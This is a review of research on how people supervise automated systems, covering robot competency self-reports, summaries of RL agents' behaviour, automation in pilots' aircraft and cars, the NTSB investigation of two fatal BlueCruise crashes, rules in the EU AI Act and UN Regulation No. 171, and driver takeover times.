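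The robot was a small wheeled vehicle in a 4 by 10 meter laboratory area. It followed waypoints from a conventional route planner and could not steer around anything unexpected. During each run, someone placed a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, and its position soon differed from the one its simulator had predicted. This mismatch triggered new simulations that included the box, and the display changed to "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove the robot around the box with a game controller and handed control back. After another round of simulations, the display showed "very good confidence", the supervisor approved, and the robot finished the course.

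The first report in this sequence prompts the operator to take over. The second shows when it is safe to hand control back, which people supervising robots may find harder to judge than when to take over. In the demonstration, however, the supervisor had built the system, knew about the box and could see through the robot's camera, so he already knew what the robot reported.

The delay would also rule out many uses. In the team's simulation experiments, checking whether an observation was surprising took about 3 milliseconds, and making the new forecast took about 46 seconds. A stationary robot in front of a box can wait that long, but a moving vehicle would need a much faster simulator or a safe way to stop while it calculates.

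Conlon and colleagues first tested updated forecasts with RL policies in simulation, without a human supervisor. They expected such reports to help operators decide when to rely on a robot and to reduce their workload. A later study, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, set out to test this with 21 participants. They explored an area with a real ground robot while also working on other tasks. The robot predicted its competence in advance and revised its predictions on the way. The other tasks matter because a report is most useful to an operator who can't watch the robot all the time. The study's project page describes its aim but gives no results.

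More recent work has moved closer to learned controllers but has added little evidence about people. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025) applies the same kind of report to a drone on a simulated reconnaissance mission with several targets. It measures how much computation the reports require and shows that they change when the drone becomes less able to achieve its objectives. It discusses how a human partner would use the reports but presents no results on this.

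The lack of human data partly reflects what the funders asked for. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA's competency-awareness programme had its contractors measure four things:

- **Coverage:** whether the assessment includes everything that affects competence.
- **Correctness:** whether it gets the effect of each influence right.
- **Fidelity:** whether it predicts the level of competence accurately.
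- **Reliability:** whether the agent maintains the level it states.

A system could do well on all four while its operators misread the display or ignored it.

### Showing people selected behavior

A label such as "good" sums up an agent in one word. Some researchers instead show people recordings of reinforcement learning (RL) agents at work, so that viewers can judge the agents' strengths and weaknesses for themselves. Nobody can watch thousands of hours of an agent driving, so software selects a few moments, and what viewers learn depends on how it selects them.

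Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS method (2018) picks situations in which the agent's choice matters most by its own estimates. It subtracts the worst action's value from the best, which is also how IxDRL measures riskiness when an agent has an action-value function *Q*:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Huang and colleagues, in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), use a similar idea but compare the best action with the average of all *n* actions. A state is critical if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold:

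$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

The two formulas can rank situations differently. Suppose the warehouse robot has four actions:

| Situation | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 10, 10, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loading dock with a drop on one side | 10, 9, 9, 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Narrow ramp | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

The first formula gives the dock and the ramp equal importance because the robot could take a disastrous action at either. The second gives the ramp much more importance because only one action there is safe. An operator who wants to know where a small error would do serious harm should see the ramp first, but the dock is just as relevant to a list of things the robot must never do.

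Amir and Amir tested their summaries with agents that played a version of Pac-Man. People who watched the selected clips judged the agents' ability more accurately than people who watched clips chosen without regard to importance. One version of the method skips moments that closely resemble one already in the summary. Without this step, a short video can fill with near-identical escapes from the same corner.

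Huang and colleagues studied the operator's decisions more directly, and found that people who saw what a policy treated as critical made better-informed decisions about whether to deploy it and when to take control. This works because people can compare the policy's critical states with the situations they consider critical themselves. Drivers know that a pedestrian stepping off the curb demands an immediate response, so if the policy's list contains no pedestrians, the operator has a reason to take over near crosswalks.

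The comparison depends on the operator noticing that something is missing, which is difficult with a short video. If none of the five clips shows a pedestrian, the policy may ignore pedestrians, or other moments may have scored higher. A video of every moment that scored above a stated threshold would be more informative, but it might take too long to watch.

Both methods also rely on the agent's own values. Israelsen and colleagues point out that critical states are informative only so far as the designers specified the reward correctly and the policy covers the states that matter. If a robot's value function treats wet floors like dry ones, its actions on a wet floor will differ little in value, and the software will leave wet floors out of the summary. The omission will reassure an operator who hopes to learn about hazards from the summary, though one who already worries about puddles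 may notice it.

In a user study published in 2020, Sequeira and Gervasio compared several ways of selecting moments of an agent's behavior to show people. They made short video clips of RL agents with different abilities and limitations, and chose each set of clips using different measures of what made a moment interesting. They found that some measures conveyed an agent's competence better than others, and that using a variety of measures helped people understand what each agent could and could not do.

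Choosing clips by a single measure could mislead supervisors. Clips from the moments of highest estimated value show the agent when it is about to succeed, which makes a weak agent look strong. In the team's later Breakout data, one group of stretches averaged 12 points and another averaged 318. A video drawn only from high-value moments could come entirely from the second group. Clips of the agent's least confident moments could make a strong agent look hesitant, even when its uncertainty is harmless, as it was for the one-legged robot in mid-air.

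A selection of striking moments doesn't show how often they occur. The delivery robot described earlier succeeded on 99% of all its runs but only 60% of its runs in fog. A video of its most difficult moments might mostly show runs in fog. This would help an operator decide when to watch closely, but someone deciding whether to buy the robot could easily conclude that it often fails. Each clip would need a caption giving the condition, how common it is and how often the robot succeeds in it.

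Sequeira and Gervasio criticize the earlier summary methods for giving a limited view of competence and for applying only to certain kinds of tabular RL, in which the agent stores a separate value for every state. The first criticism is fair, but the restriction to tables is less fundamental, since a neural network that estimates action values provides everything the two formulas need. Their own later toolkit sorts entire stretches of play into groups, which preserves the information about frequency that is lost in highlights, but it is still unknown how an operator would interpret the groups.

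### Pilots and RL-trained flight agents

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) is a rare case in which professionals supervised agents trained with reinforcement learning. It used dogfighting, or close combat between aircraft, as its test problem. DARPA's larger aim was for pilots to leave maneuvering to software while they managed a wider battle, which they would do only if they trusted the software.

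In the programme's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, an RL agent from the company Heron Systems won every round against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agent received exact information about its opponent's position, which a pilot in a real aircraft has to work out from sight and sensors. The contest showed that the agent was highly competent under those conditions, but it did not test whether a pilot could recognize when they no longer held.

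To study trust, the programme put pilots in a jet trainer with instruments that recorded their physiological responses and where they looked. The researchers expected pilots who trusted the software to attend to the battle-management task, and those who doubted it to keep checking the aircraft. This is a realistic version of the gaze measure used in other trust research and has the same weakness, since a demanding second task can also draw a pilot's eyes away from the aircraft.

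RL agents later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could disengage them. DARPA announced in 2024 that the aircraft had flown practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the agent during them. This is evidence that the agents could fly within agreed safety limits, but like any low intervention rate, it is ambiguous evidence about supervision. The safety pilots had no failure to catch, so the flights could not show whether they would have caught one in time. They were also test pilots on carefully planned flights, with far more preparation than an ordinary squadron could give everyone.

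### How far the results carry over to trained operators

The participants in the online studies were adults with a few minutes of training and a few points at stake. A professional who supervises one kind of robot for years would differ from them in several ways, and these differences wouldn't all affect the results in the same direction.

Experience should make a worthless report easier to detect. Suppose a robot succeeds on 95% of the trips it labels "good" and 50% of those it labels "bad". After 20 trips with each label, an operator would expect about one failure on the good trips and ten on the bad. If the labels were random, the two counts would be similar, and most people would notice. Participants in the crater-grid experiment never had that many trips, so they might have stopped following random reports in a longer job.

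That reassurance is weaker when failures are rare. If the robot fails on 0.1% of "good" trips and 1% of "bad" ones, an operator could need years to learn from experience whether the labels predict failure. Professionals who supervise reliable machines may therefore depend on the accuracy of a self-assessment as much as the novices did, and someone else would have to test that accuracy.

Watching robots at work can also change how operators supervise them. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 search-and-rescue missions with teams of real robots, some with an operator in charge and others fully autonomous. After watching the autonomous missions, operators rated the robots as more competent, trusted them more and were less likely to intervene in later missions. The study did not compare watching the robots with receiving reports about them.

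Whether fewer interventions are an improvement depends on which ones operators stop making. Operators of robot teams can help by sending robots to unexplored ground or guiding them through difficult terrain, but they can also interfere when the robots are managing well. An operator who has watched several good missions may stop doing both. A report specific to the terrain ahead could in principle help operators keep making the useful interventions.

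The setting closest to real use so far is a simulated Mars mission. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024), Conlon and the mission's commander, Pawel Sawicki, describe how a six-member crew spent two weeks at a research station in the Utah desert, using a self-assessing robot to film sites nearby. Before each task, the robot reported whether it was likely to reach the area, avoid obstacles and have enough battery to return. It completed every survey the crew requested, despite some early technical problems.

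The crew had no robot without reports to compare against, so it's unclear from the completed surveys whether the reports improved anyone's decisions. Sawicki's main practical lesson was how robust the system had to be for someone in a spacesuit to use it outdoors. He also co-wrote the team's journal article on the deployment, *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025).

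The mission did reproduce one condition that online experiments lack, the communication delay between Mars and Earth. When the robot had a problem, the crew could not phone Conlon in Colorado and had to send an email and wait for a reply. An operator in that position has to rely on what the robot displays and what they learned before the mission to make decisions.

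## What drivers are told before they use automation

Most drivers of partly automated cars have to rely on what they learned about the car before setting off, from the manual, a salesperson, advertising, the product's name and their first few drives. Many of these sources are poor. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a Boston-area study in which many salespeople gave inadequate or wrong accounts of safety-critical systems. It also cites a survey in which people were more likely to think it safe to do other things while driving with a system called "Autopilot" than with similar systems under other names.

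Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows behind a slower car, while the driver steers. A Level 2 system also steers, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. None of the studies below used a controller known to have been trained by reinforcement learning.

### Accurate, incomplete and wrong descriptions

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out the system's possible problems, and one added problems that did not exist. Participants then made three trips in a driving simulator over six weeks.

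According to Singer and Jenness's summary, the groups began with very different beliefs about the system, but these beliefs moved towards the truth as people drove. People who had read the accurate or the incomplete description started with more trust than those who had read about imaginary problems. Trust then generally rose among those given the accurate description or the imaginary problems, but fell among those given the incomplete description, who ended with the least trust of the three groups. A manufacturer therefore gains little by hiding a system's limits, because drivers who discover them unprepared lose confidence. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* adds that the more effort people need to correct their mental model, the less they trust and accept the system.

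Drivers can correct a mistaken belief only if they meet a situation that contradicts it. In a later study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues trained 15 newcomers to adaptive cruise control (ACC) and had them drive the same route on real roads ten times over two months. Learning and trust leveled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours. By then, limits the drivers had heard about in training but never met on the road tended to drop out of their mental models. This is a serious safety problem because the most dangerous limits may be ones a driver meets once in several years.

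### One system under two names

Singer and Jenness tested how much the presentation of a system matters when the facts stay the same. They recruited 90 people near Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. The test car was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped motorways. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. The researchers covered every logo.

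Half of the participants learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what the system could do and how much work it would save them. In each group, some people read a printed guide, some watched a video of about seven minutes, and some rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system on a motorway. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. In the AutonoDrive video, however, the narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly and flatly. The driver in that video smiled with her hands behind her head.

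After this training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over at all times. But in all eight collision scenarios on the questionnaire, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a crash by itself. It was also more confident that the car would handle seven of 18 other situations, including slowing down for a toll booth with a 10 mph limit, which the system could not do. AutonoDrive participants were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system.

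Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with a researcher beside them, and answered many of the same questions again.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
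| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

The experiment changed the name, wording, pictures and tone together, so it does not show how much of the difference came from the name. Spending more time with hands off the wheel is not in itself misuse, since Super Cruise allows it. The false beliefs are more worrying, because a driver who thinks the car monitors the lanes on either side has less reason to check them.

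The drive did not correct these beliefs. The two groups' answers differed significantly in all eight collision scenarios before the drive and in only three afterwards. The gap narrowed mainly because the DriveAssist group, which had been more cautious, became more confident in five of the eight scenarios, moving closer to the AutonoDrive group's overconfidence. The AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly. The share of DriveAssist participants who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve when its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%.

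Drivers' beliefs about the automation became more accurate in Beggiato and Krems's simulator but less accurate in this study. The most likely reason is that drivers see almost no failures in half an hour on a quiet motorway. Participants seem to have taken a smooth drive as evidence that the automation could also handle deer and tight curves, which they had not encountered.

Demonstrations may carry the same risk. Drivers who had ridden along with the researcher rated their training more useful for learning to switch the system on than drivers who had watched the video did. They also kept their feet away from the pedals the most, at 79% of the time, compared with 58% for readers of the guide and 49% for viewers of the video. Near the halfway point, the system handed back control without advance notice, with a beep and a flashing red light on the wheel. Of the drivers with reported times,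 58 took the wheel within four seconds and 15 took longer. Those who had seen the demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds, while the name made no significant difference. This result is tentative because the researchers chose the four-second limit after looking at the spread of response times, and they sometimes told slow drivers to take the wheel.

People's sense of having understood the training is a weak guide to its quality. In *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, participants who received multimedia training felt more familiar with driving automation than those who had only the owner's manual. Participants generally understood what the technologies were for, but were less sure how to activate them, when to use them and what the warnings meant.

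### Drivers who knew the limit and still crashed

A driver can also know about a limit and fail to act on it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a track in Sweden. The critical test involved 76 drivers in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself. A safety driver actually controlled it from the back seat, so the car behaved almost perfectly.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 16 of the 76 drivers had read written instructions and the other 60 had received more detailed classroom training. The researchers told all of them to supervise the car continuously and step in whenever necessary, and gave examples of things the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too long or too often received reminders, and 30 of the 76 also had to keep their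 hands on the wheel.

For 30 minutes, the test car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h without trouble. The vehicle ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 meters away. Drivers had glimpsed the object about eight seconds earlier from the top of a rise. The test car did not brake or warn the driver, who had about three seconds to avoid the object.

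Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit it. Keeping their hands on the wheel did not help:

| | Hit the inflatable car | Hit the garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

In the last two seconds, all but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road. Yet of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% of this group said they had expected the car to act.

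Pipkorn and colleagues coded each driver's movements from video. Drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation and those who reported low trust both showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the high-trust drivers steered later. The typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before the object and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before it, which at 70 km/h is about 37 and 21 meters away. The 46 high-trust drivers had all 21 crashes.

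This suggests that the crucial step was concluding that the car would not deal with the object, rather than noticing it. A driver can remember the general statement "The car may not detect objects in the lane" and repeat it in a test. But to act on it, the driver has to recognize that the bag ahead is such an object and give up an expectation built over half an hour of good driving, all within three seconds. Waiting to see whether the car will react uses up the time needed to steer. Pipkorn and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the brain compares what it sees with what it predicts. A driver who predicts that the car will brake lets the object grow larger for longer before taking it as a sign that something is wrong.

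The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing. A German simulator study that Singer and Jenness describe gives firmer evidence that trust delays action, because the researchers gave drivers introductory material beforehand that either promoted or lowered trust in the automation. The simulated system was Level 3, which means it drives under limited conditions and lets drivers look away until it signals them to take over. Drivers given the trust-promoting material looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

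In the Swedish experiment, instructions, reminders, open eyes and hands on the wheel together failed to protect more than a quarter of drivers, even though the test took place within an hour or so of the training. Owners who read a manual once and then drive for years have much longer to forget. Because every driver in the experiment received some instructions, it can't show how many would have crashed without them, so the instructions may still have helped.

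### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules, examined two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode drove into a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid it.

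In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, 2024, the Ford was traveling about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked mostly at that screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and his three glances at the road totaled at most 0.4 seconds. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why the car had stopped there.

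On March 3, 2024, a Ford traveling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai stopped behind a broken-down Toyota. The crash killed the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. The NTSB attributes it to the Ford driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone.

The car's monitoring system did little to prevent either crash. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and triggers an alert when the driver looks away from the road for five seconds in a row. A glance back of 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so a driver could avoid every alert while looking at the road only about 4% of the time. In San Antonio, the system alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but he went back to looking at the screen. It classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, throughout the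 last five seconds. In Philadelphia, the system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

The manual also did not mention that, above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. It did warn that the system was not a crash-avoidance system and that drivers had to keep their eyes on the road. Ford told investigators that it had chosen this limit because sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars at long range, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. It believed its approach to false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry. It also said it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to respond to a stationary car under conditions like those of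 the two crashes.

The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation led to the drivers' distraction in both cases. It inferred this from what the drivers did, and the data do not show what either driver believed BlueCruise would do. People also look at navigation screens in cars they steer themselves. The San Antonio driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and declined through his lawyer to be interviewed by the NTSB. Still, a driver steering by hand could hardly have stayed in the lane at 75 mph with so few glances at the road, so the automation at least made this behavior possible.

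The report makes six new recommendations:

- **To Ford:** change the monitoring in new vehicles so that it detects many short distractions in a row, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and gives alerts at intervals that keep the driver's eyes off the road for as little time as possible.
- **To Ford:** keep automatic emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is active in new vehicles, and use speed-limit settings that prevent excessive speeding.
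- **To the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator:** make three features compulsory in new cars with Level 2 systems, namely monitoring that minimizes disengagement and misuse, recording of data about the automation, and automatic notice to the manufacturer after a serious crash.
- **To the US Department of Transportation:** issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

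The third item covers three recommendations. The board did not ask Ford to rewrite its manual or train its customers in any of the six. When announcing the findings, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said manufacturers and federal regulators are responsible for safe design, monitoring and use (NTSB, 2026).

### Whether better information can prevent misuse

Supporters of driver education argue that people misuse automation because they misunderstand it, so clearer manuals, accurate system names and better training should reduce misuse. Critics reply that however well people understand a machine, they cannot keep watching it when it nearly always works, and that only monitoring drivers and building limits into the system will help. Few specialists rely on education alone. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026), which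 came out of a workshop on educating drivers, calls consumer education "just one means" to appropriate use.

The case for informing drivers is strongest where the information changes what they expect. The AutonoDrive materials created false beliefs that the DriveAssist materials mostly avoided, and a carmaker could fix a misleading name or video at little cost. Information may also help drivers direct their attention. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognize situations where automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed how they monitored the road before these failures, and took over sooner than they did when a failure was unpredictable. All 16 were trained, so the study does not show how much of this they would have done without training.

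In other cases, such as the BlueCruise crashes, giving drivers more information can do little. The San Antonio driver's manual told him to keep his eyes on the road, and he received two alerts in the last half-minute before the crash. He might have watched more carefully or driven more slowly if he had also known about the 65 mph rule, but no evidence shows that he would have. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and speeding, which was dangerous regardless of what she knew about BlueCruise.

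Stricter monitoring would probably have produced more alerts in San Antonio, where the driver's eyes were on a screen. It would have helped the drivers on the Swedish track much less, since they crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues found that their reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but that this was not enough. Even an attentive driver may be slower to act with automation on. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people in a driving simulator made their first relevant maneuver significantly later with hands-off automation than when they drove manually.

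Limits built into the car work even if the driver is drunk, distracted or mistaken. At 72 mph, the Ford in Philadelphia had about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the 45 mph speed limit, and the NTSB concludes that at the lower speed its safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. But such limits have to address the actual danger. In San Antonio, emergency braking was already on but did not detect the Honda, so requiring it to stay on would not have prevented that crash.

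Overall, the evidence favors relying on design in the last few seconds before a crash and on information for drivers' earlier decisions, such as whether to use the system at night, in a work zone or above 65 mph. Consistent with this, Victor and colleagues recommend either automation that does not depend on the driver at all or an assistance system that keeps the driver so involved that nobody could mistake it for a self-driving car.

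Developers can also warn drivers only about limits they know of. Ford could have printed the 65 mph rule in the manual because its engineers had written the rule, but a learned policy may have equally sharp limits that its developers have never found.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations and people who use the system in their work, to follow the instructions, monitor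 the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They apply from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law.

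These three articles largely exclude cars, which have their own approval rules. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take its requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 26 is not among those requirements, and a private motorist would not count as a deployer anyway. The operator of a heating network could therefore have a legal right under the Act to an adequate explanation of an AI controller's limits, while the owner of a Level 2 car has to rely on vehicle law.

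For cars, the main international rule is UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance systems, which took effect in September 2024. It covers systems that continuously help with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, which broadly means Level 2. Manufacturers must explain the system's capabilities and limits in accessible material and must not describe it in ways that mislead customers. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and give escalating warnings if not. The regulation applies in countries that have adopted it, which include those in the EU but not the United States. The NTSB found no comparable US federal guidance covering the two Fords.

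## Live warnings and the driver's takeover

The manual's warning about fog helps only if the driver remembers it when the fog arrives. A live warning applies to the road the car is on now, so the driver has less to remember, but it may leave only seconds to respond.

### From the warning to the first response

A takeover has six stages. The software detects that it is near a limit and warns the driver. The driver then looks up, works out what is happening, steers or brakes, and steadies the car. Most studies time only the part from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input, and call it the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers usually count an input once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel.

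The largest set of measurements comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Only five of the studies used a real car.

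At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 meters per second, so it travels about 91 meters in an average takeover time. If the driver then has to stop, the total distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* the takeover time and *a* the deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 m/s², stopping takes another 79 meters, for a total of 170.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which shows what lengthens or shortens the response:

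| | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.72 s | 91 m |
| Added by holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s | 44 m |
| Added by having had both eyes closed | 1.19 s | 40 m |
| Added by a warning with no sound or vibration | 1.41 s | 47 m |
| Saved on a driver's second takeover | 1.00 s | 33 m |

The figures for closed eyes and silent warnings each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers in the studies were faster on their second takeover, but real drivers may go months without a takeover and so get little of this practice.

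When researchers tested drivers with and without a warning in the same experiment, the warning shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds. Comparisons between studies can misleadingly suggest the opposite, since drivers took 2.75 seconds on average in studies with a warning and 2.40 in studies without one. The studies with warnings more often simulated cars that let drivers do something else, and those drivers were less ready to take over.

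Takeovers on real roads may be quicker. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from it. The times are probably short because such records come from test programs, where drivers are paid to expect trouble.

Average takeover times are a poor basis for deciding how early to warn drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), who also worked on the meta-analysis, note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Takeover times are also skewed by a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which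 is common for such data, about one driver in 12 would have needed more than seven seconds. These drivers were in no immediate danger, though, and some might have responded faster if they had been.

Seven seconds is the warning that researchers have most often given distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues call this the time budget and divide it into two parts:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

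The buffer is the time left for the maneuver itself. Across ten studies, the time budgets researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This is only a rough guide, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Another study found that four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a rate set in advance.

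Giving drivers more warning helps only up to a point. They use some of the extra time before taking over, and Zhang and colleagues found that longer time budgets raised takeover times by 1.35 seconds on average. If the warning comes much too early, drivers may see nothing wrong and take it for a false alarm.

Still, the two averages add up to 8.65 seconds, or 288 meters at 120 km/h. In dense fog, a camera cannot see a stopped car at that distance. A timely warning would therefore have to respond to the fog itself, before the camera can detect the car.

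### Why watching is poor preparation

The times above end when the driver first moves the wheel or the pedal, and that movement may be the wrong one. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked on industrial process control, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including situations the designers could not work out how to handle. Meanwhile, the operator gets less practice. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one and may overcorrect when taking control.

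Operators who have only been watching a process also lack a current picture of it. They have to work out how it has been behaving and what is likely to happen next, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Bainbridge notes that plant operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver has only seconds. Bainbridge also cites evidence that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so a driver can't be expected to have kept up by watching carefully throughout.

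Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of situation awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program built on rules rather than a learned policy, until the system failed. Those with less situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much of the decision people had kept for themselves, and Endsley and Kiris attribute it mainly to people switching from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer.

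Drivers show a similar effect after taking the wheel. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off, which is more than a kilometer at 120 km/h. Measuring only the time to the first steering movement would have greatly underestimated how long these drivers took to return to normal driving.

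*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene and being able to control the car, which develop at different speeds. A car that checks only whether the driver's eyes are on the road checks only the first of these. The drivers on the Swedish test track who waited for the car to brake had watched an obstacle approach but had not formed the intention to intervene.

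A warning could be better timed if it began before a takeover was necessary. Some displays therefore show the system's confidence continuously, so that the driver can start paying attention as that confidence falls.

### Displays that show confidence continuously

The icing experiment mentioned earlier is among the strongest evidence for such displays. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft but left the flying to them. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for roughly opposite responses, so following wrong advice can make a stall more likely.

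Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its confidence, which changed during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy better. The reversals are especially relevant to supervision, because a single warning at the start does little to help an operator recover from a wrong decision.

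Simulator studies have tested whether showing drivers an automated car's uncertainty helps them take over. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 Swedish drivers use an automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope, and on average they took control faster when they had to. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who saw it kept a longer time to collision when the automation failed and seemed to understand the situation better.

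In *Automation transparency*, Kunze and colleagues (2019) displayed uncertainty as a stylized heartbeat with a number while drivers worked on a visual search task. Drivers matched how much they looked at the road to the level of uncertainty and took over more safely.

Drivers with the display trusted the car less in Helldin's study and more in Beller's. Both papers presented their results as good news, but average ratings do not show whether trust became better calibrated, so the takeover results are better evidence.

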